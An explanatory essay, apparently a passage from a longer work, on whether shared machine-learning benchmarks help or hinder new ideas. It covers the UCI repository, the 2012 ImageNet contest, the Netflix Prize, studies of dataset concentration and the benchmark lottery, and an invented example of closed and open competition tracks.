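Researchers have argued over whether shared tests help or hinder new ideas for almost as long as they have had shared datasets. In 1987 David Aha, a PhD student at the University of California, Irvine (UCI), set up a public archive of machine-learning datasets. He recalled in a news article from UCI (2019) that he wanted a place where people studying supervised learning could share datasets and descriptions of them. He started with a few that a fellow student, Jeff Schlimmer, had gathered, and did not publicise the archive until it had at least 25. By March 1990 it held 48, according to its overview file, UCI (1990). Most came as a table of attributes and values with a separate documentation file.

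Earlier researchers had often tested their programs on data they made themselves. Frank Rosenblatt, for example, tested the perceptron, an early neural network, on artificial images of the letters E and X. According to *Datasets*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, using real data shows that a researcher did not invent examples to suit the algorithm, and using a well-known dataset makes it less likely that she searched for one that suited it. The chapter quotes the computer scientist Pat Langley, who recalls that researchers quickly adopted the UCI repository because it was easy to use and let them compare their results with earlier ones on the same tasks.

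These comparisons were looser than those on MNIST or the Penn Treebank because many of the repository's datasets had no official split and many were tiny. Iris, the most popular, has 150 flowers, so an accuracy of 95% has a standard error of about 1.8 points even if every flower is used once for testing.

In 1995 the computer scientist Lorenza Saitta complained that the repository encouraged dull papers, in which researchers slightly modified a known algorithm and reported a small gain. On a dataset like Iris, a one-point gain could also easily be luck.

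### The 2012 ImageNet contest

The best-known counterexample to Saitta's complaint is the 2012 ImageNet contest, which a neural network won when most researchers preferred other methods. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, explain that neural networks had fallen out of favour because they were slow and unpredictable to train. Rivals such as support vector machines, which separate classes by the widest possible margin, had attractive mathematical guarantees. Benchmarks at the time gave little reason to prefer neural networks. On the MNIST leaderboard of February 1999, which *Datasets* reprints, the best support vector machine and the neural network LeNet-5 both had an error rate of 0.8%.

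Contestants in 2012 had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They could name five categories for each photograph, and an answer counted as wrong only if the right category was not among the five. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the network now called AlexNet. The contest's published results include these scores:

| Entry | Training images | Error rate |
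|---|---|---|
| Toronto's neural networks | Supplied images plus others from ImageNet | 15.3% |
| Toronto's neural networks | Supplied images only | 16.4% |
| Best entry from another team | Supplied images only | 26.2% |

With 100,000 test images, the standard error of the difference between the last two scores is less than 0.2 points, so luck cannot explain a lead of nearly 10. Koch and Peterson describe the design as almost the same as that of a 1989 network, enlarged from about 10,000 adjustable numbers to 60 million. Graphics cards, which can do many calculations at once, made it possible to train a network of that size.

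The contest's organisers chose the photographs and the scoring, and experts in the rival methods did their own tuning. If the Toronto team had instead tested its network on its own photographs, a sceptic could have replied that the photographs were easy, that the team had tuned the rival methods badly, or that the scoring was generous. Many sceptics already used the same test to judge their own work. Nobody had a theory of why the network worked, but sceptics could accept the result without one.

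A shared test also helped an overlooked method in the Netflix Prize, a contest from 2006 to 2009 to predict how people would rate films. As early as 1998, researchers had proposed recommending films using matrix factorisation, which describes each viewer and each film by a short list of numbers, but it was not clear that this beat the usual approach of finding similar viewers or films. *Datasets* credits the contest's leaderboard with showing that it did, largely through a contestant with the pseudonym Simon Funk.

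Koch and Peterson see the DARPA speech tests as an earlier case. A statistical recogniser, of a kind linguists had derided as "dumb engineering", beat a rule-based one, although the first round did not test the two systems under the same conditions.

Fixed tests had also worked against neural networks. *Datasets* gives support vector machines' good results on digits as one reason interest in neural networks declined in the 1990s. A shared test can help an unfashionable method only if the task reveals the method's advantage, and classifying small images of digits did not reveal that of neural networks.

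### The case against standardisation

The argument that standard benchmarks suppress new ideas has three premises:

1. Reviewers reward record scores on standard datasets, so a paper with a new idea and a mediocre score is hard to publish.
2. Established methods have had years of tuning on those datasets, so even a promising new idea usually starts with a mediocre score.
3. Questions without a dataset go unstudied, because researchers have no score to report.

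If all three hold, the safest career is to make small changes to the leading method. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) give a recent version of this argument in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*. They borrow the biological term "exaptation", for a trait that evolved for one function and later became important for another. Ideas can also become important for a new purpose, but only if somebody keeps working on them in the meantime. One of their examples is the LSTM, a neural network for sequences such as speech, which appeared in 1997, attracted few citations for a decade, and later powered voice assistants.

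### Whether reviewers insist on records

The evidence for the first premise is mostly testimony. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues write in *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) that reviewers commonly tell authors they should have tested a method on a particular dataset, or that it does not hold the record there. They also checked papers with more than 500 citations that proposed improvements to pretrained language models, and all of them reported results on GLUE, a popular collection of language tasks. This shows how strong the custom was among successful papers, but not what happened to papers that ignored it.

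Koch and Peterson, who interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, conclude that record scores became necessary, though not sufficient, for acceptance at major venues. "Necessary" is too strong. The 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones, explicitly did not claim that its images were better than those from existing methods. Lotfi and colleagues use this case to show that scores can miss the value of an idea, and one reviewer did doubt that the paper was strong enough. But a leading conference accepted it, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning.

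Nobody knows how many good ideas reviewers have rejected for lack of a record score. Counting them would be difficult because nobody learns the worth of an idea that is never developed. Lotfi and colleagues concede this and compare the problem to conservation, where biologists want to protect species without knowing which will matter.

### The head start of established methods

The second premise has better support. In the tabular-data study described earlier, tuning two methods more carefully erased every strong pattern in a well-known comparison. Dehghani and colleagues add that a researcher who joins a benchmark late must compete with specialised tricks that others have accumulated for it. Researchers who follow the leading method can copy its code and settings and even start from its trained weights, but someone with a very different method must start from scratch.

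Established methods also have faster software. Barham and Isard (2019), in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, argue that engineers keep making five-year-old benchmarks run faster while making unusual ideas harder to explore. Hardware makers and compiler writers concentrate on a few large, heavily optimised routines, and developers then build programming tools around them. One of their examples is the capsule network, whose units exchange small groups of numbers, representing properties such as an object's position and orientation, instead of single numbers. The standard routines did not suit this calculation. Barham and Isard say that acceptable speed is so hard to get outside the mainstream that researchers give up. Their example does not show that capsule networks would have beaten ordinary networks if they had been easier to run.

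The history of machine translation is similarly ambiguous. Researchers had neural translation systems by 1997, but statistical systems dominated until about 2014. Lotfi and colleagues think benchmarks delayed the change by requiring neural systems to be competitive as soon as they appeared, but acknowledge that benchmarks eventually showed neural systems were better. Computers were much less powerful in 1997 and collections of translated text were much smaller, so the change might have taken just as long without benchmarks.

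Established methods have better software and more experienced users whether or not research groups share datasets. Standard datasets put new methods at a further disadvantage because researchers have already found the settings that make established methods work best on them. Standard datasets also prevent inventors from testing a new method only where it does well. This can hide a method's strengths, but without this restriction readers cannot tell a real strength from a lucky choice of data.

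### Concentration on a few datasets

To find out how widely researchers spread their work, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, analysed records from Papers With Code, a website that linked papers to the datasets they used. Their main analysis covered 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as face recognition and sentiment analysis. For each task they calculated the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income:

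G = [n / (n − 1)] × (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all ordered pairs) / (2n² × average use)

Here n is the number of datasets and xᵢ is how often papers used dataset i. The coefficient is 0 if papers use every dataset equally and 1 if they all use the same one. Suppose a task has four datasets, with 60, 25, 10 and 5 uses. The differences add up to 360 and the average use is 25, so

G = (4/3) × 360 / (2 × 16 × 25) = 0.60.

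That was the median for a task in 2020. After adjusting for task size and age, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. The trend was weaker for language tasks, and its direction there depended on the statistical model. Across all tasks, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses. According to Communications of the ACM, only eight datasets appeared more than 500 times each, while most appeared in fewer than ten papers.

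Researchers often used datasets made for other tasks, even though datasets made for their own were available. In the median task, 62.5% of the different datasets in use had been made for that task, but about 58% of the dataset uses in papers involved data made for another one. Only 7.5% of papers on image generation used a dataset designed for that purpose.

These figures show that research was concentrated, but not that benchmarks suppressed other questions. A field may settle on one dataset because it is good, because it is expensive to replace, or because results on it are easy to compare. The study could not detect neglected questions, since a question with no dataset would not appear in the records. Papers With Code relied on volunteers and covered recent papers better than old ones, although the main trend held up under several checks.

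Lotfi and colleagues offer a more direct reason to think that benchmarks are poorly suited to some questions. A photograph either contains a bird or it does not, but people disagree about what it means for an AI system to be interpretable or aligned with human values. If a field standardises a measure of such a quality too early, researchers may improve their scores without making progress on what they care about. Researchers can compare several measures before settling on one, whereas refusing to measure these qualities would not solve the problem.

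### The benchmark lottery

A method's reputation also depends on which tasks a benchmark includes. Dehghani and colleagues took the scores of 55 models on the eight language tasks of the SuperGLUE benchmark and ranked the models by average score on each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks. Six different models came first in at least one ranking. The order of the top three or top five varied even more, with almost 60 different orders among the 70 rankings.

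They found similar disagreement in other fields. Across 19 image tasks, the ranking of 32 models on a single task correlated with their overall ranking at only about 0.60 on average, and negatively for some tasks. In Long Range Arena, which tests models on long sequences, the model with the best average did not come first on any of the five tasks they list.

The choice of tasks can favour one type of model. Seven of GLUE's tasks involve comparing two pieces of text. Dehghani and colleagues argue that this suits Transformers, the design behind most language models, because they can relate every word in one text to every word in the other. If the tasks had been of another, equally reasonable kind, researchers might have put more effort into other designs.

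However, "lottery" exaggerates the role of chance. Many of the 55 models were variants of the Transformer, and models with similar scores can easily change places. The experiment included no method that the field had overlooked, so it cannot show that the field chose the wrong one. On a single task such as ImageNet classification, the rankings changed little when models were tested on new photographs. The results are a good reason to publish scores for each task alongside the average, although doing so makes it easier to overfit the test set on a leaderboard that accepts many submissions.

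### Why methods narrowed after 2012

Koch and Peterson make the broadest claim, that benchmarking prepared the way for a "monoculture" of ever-larger neural networks. They searched 90,000 papers from 14 leading venues, published between 1993 and 2018, for keywords associated with five approaches to machine learning. Papers on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, increased sharply in 2013. The number on other approaches stayed roughly level, so their share of the fast-growing field fell.

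The timing makes it unlikely that benchmarks alone caused this. By Koch and Peterson's account, benchmarks had shaped the field since the late 1980s, and several kinds of method flourished side by side for the next 25 years. Around 2012, researchers gained access to graphics cards and very large labelled datasets, which neural networks could exploit better than other methods could. Technology companies then invested heavily. In 2022 Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion on AI research, compared with just over $6 billion from the US government. Koch and Peterson discuss all these causes but cannot separate their effects, because they have no comparable field without benchmarks.

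A good test should also narrow research to some extent. If one method's error rate is 10 percentage points lower than the next best, researchers should move to it. Narrowing does harm when the score omits something that matters. Koch and Peterson point out that early machine-learning papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, so readers could see which methods could learn from little data. Tables with a single accuracy figure have largely replaced these plots. Benchmark organisers could bring the plots back while keeping the standard dataset and split.

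### Free training and a strict test

Moritz Hardt, a co-author of the chapter *Datasets*, thinks benchmarks give researchers unusual freedom. "Anything goes as far as training is concerned," according to the chapter, so long as the model does well on a sound test. Researchers can use unfashionable methods, tricks with no theory behind them or ideas their colleagues dislike. In an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", because in theory they should not have worked.

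This defence is strong for new answers to an established question, as in 2012, but weaker for new questions. Lotfi and colleagues quote Benjamin Recht's comparison of machine learning to a "massively parallel genetic algorithm" that concentrates on goals where steady improvement is possible and ignores the rest. Researchers can choose any method to pursue the goal that the test's designers have set.

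In a 2024 essay that Lotfi and colleagues discuss, the statistician David Donoho argues that a field advances quickly once researchers share their data and code and compete on common challenges. He calls this "frictionless reproducibility". Bledsoe had to wait for Highleyman's punch cards to arrive in the mail, whereas a researcher today can download a rival's program, run it on the same test and start improving it that afternoon. The evidence that these practices speed up progress has the same weakness as the evidence for narrowing, because computers and datasets improved at the same time.

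Conferences and journals can reward work that does not set benchmark records. NeurIPS opened a track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021. *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (AIhub, 2022) notes that the study of dataset concentration won a best paper award there. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* does not require benchmark gains. Lotfi and colleagues propose that conferences rank papers separately for novelty and benchmark performance, accept the best from each list, and choose partly at random among papers of similar quality. They do not report testing this scheme.

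Rewarding people for making datasets may not be enough, since most new datasets already go unused. Koch and colleagues also recommend funding for less wealthy institutions, so that a few organisations do not determine what everyone else works on.

Another proposal is the dynamic benchmark, in which people find examples that the best current model gets wrong, add them to the data, train a new model and repeat. This should stop researchers from merely improving their scores on an old test. But Ali Shirali, Rediet Abebe and Hardt proved in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (2022) that progress can stall after only three rounds, and that disagreement among the people labelling the examples makes the problem worse. A more elaborate way of combining models and new data guarantees more progress, but is much harder to run. Progress may not stall in practice, but the possibility is a reason to check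 each new model on a fixed test as well.

### When a new method needs forbidden data

Suppose a benchmark supplies 60,000 labelled chest X-rays and forbids training on any others. A researcher invents a method that learns from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. The benchmark contains no reports, but she has 500,000 from another hospital. The benchmark's organisers have three options.

| Option | What stays comparable | What is lost |
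|---|---|---|
| Closed track: supplied data only | Methods, both with one another and with past entries | Any advantage that depends on other data |
| Open track: any declared data, same test | Complete systems on the same test images | The separate effects of method and data |
| New benchmark: X-rays with reports and a new test set | Methods that learn from reports | Comparison with old scores, until someone reruns the old methods |

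Suppose she and the organisers obtain these invented results on the existing test:

| Method | Supplied data only | With the 500,000 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 88% | 91% |
| New method | 86% | 93% |

On the closed track, the new method scores 2 points below the old one, and readers might dismiss it. On the open track, it scores 93%, 5 points above the old record, and readers might credit the method with the whole gain. But the old method reaches 91% when the reports are turned into extra labels, so 3 of the 5 points are available without the new method. All four scores are needed to show that the new method is better when reports are available and worse when they are not.

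The best choice here is to run both tracks, as DARPA did in 1993, and ask anyone who enters the open track to train an established method on the same extra data. The organisers should also check that none of the test patients appear in the new reports. If the researcher can publish the reports, the organisers can use them as the supplied data for a later closed track. A new benchmark is justified, even though its scores can't be compared with past ones, if the old test cannot measure what the method is for, such as writing a report instead of answering yes or no.

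Toronto submitted two entries to the 2012 ImageNet contest, one trained with extra images and one without. The extra images reduced the error rate by only 1.1 points, to 15.3%, and the network trained without them still led by 9.8 points. If the team had submitted only the 15.3% entry, doubters could have attributed the win to the additional data. From 2014 the contest ranked entries with and without outside data separately, and Toronto's two entries had much the same effect as entering both tracks.

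Closed tracks are still possible for language models, at least small ones. The BabyLM challenge, which ran again in 2025, allows entrants at most 100 million words of training text, so nobody can win just by collecting more.
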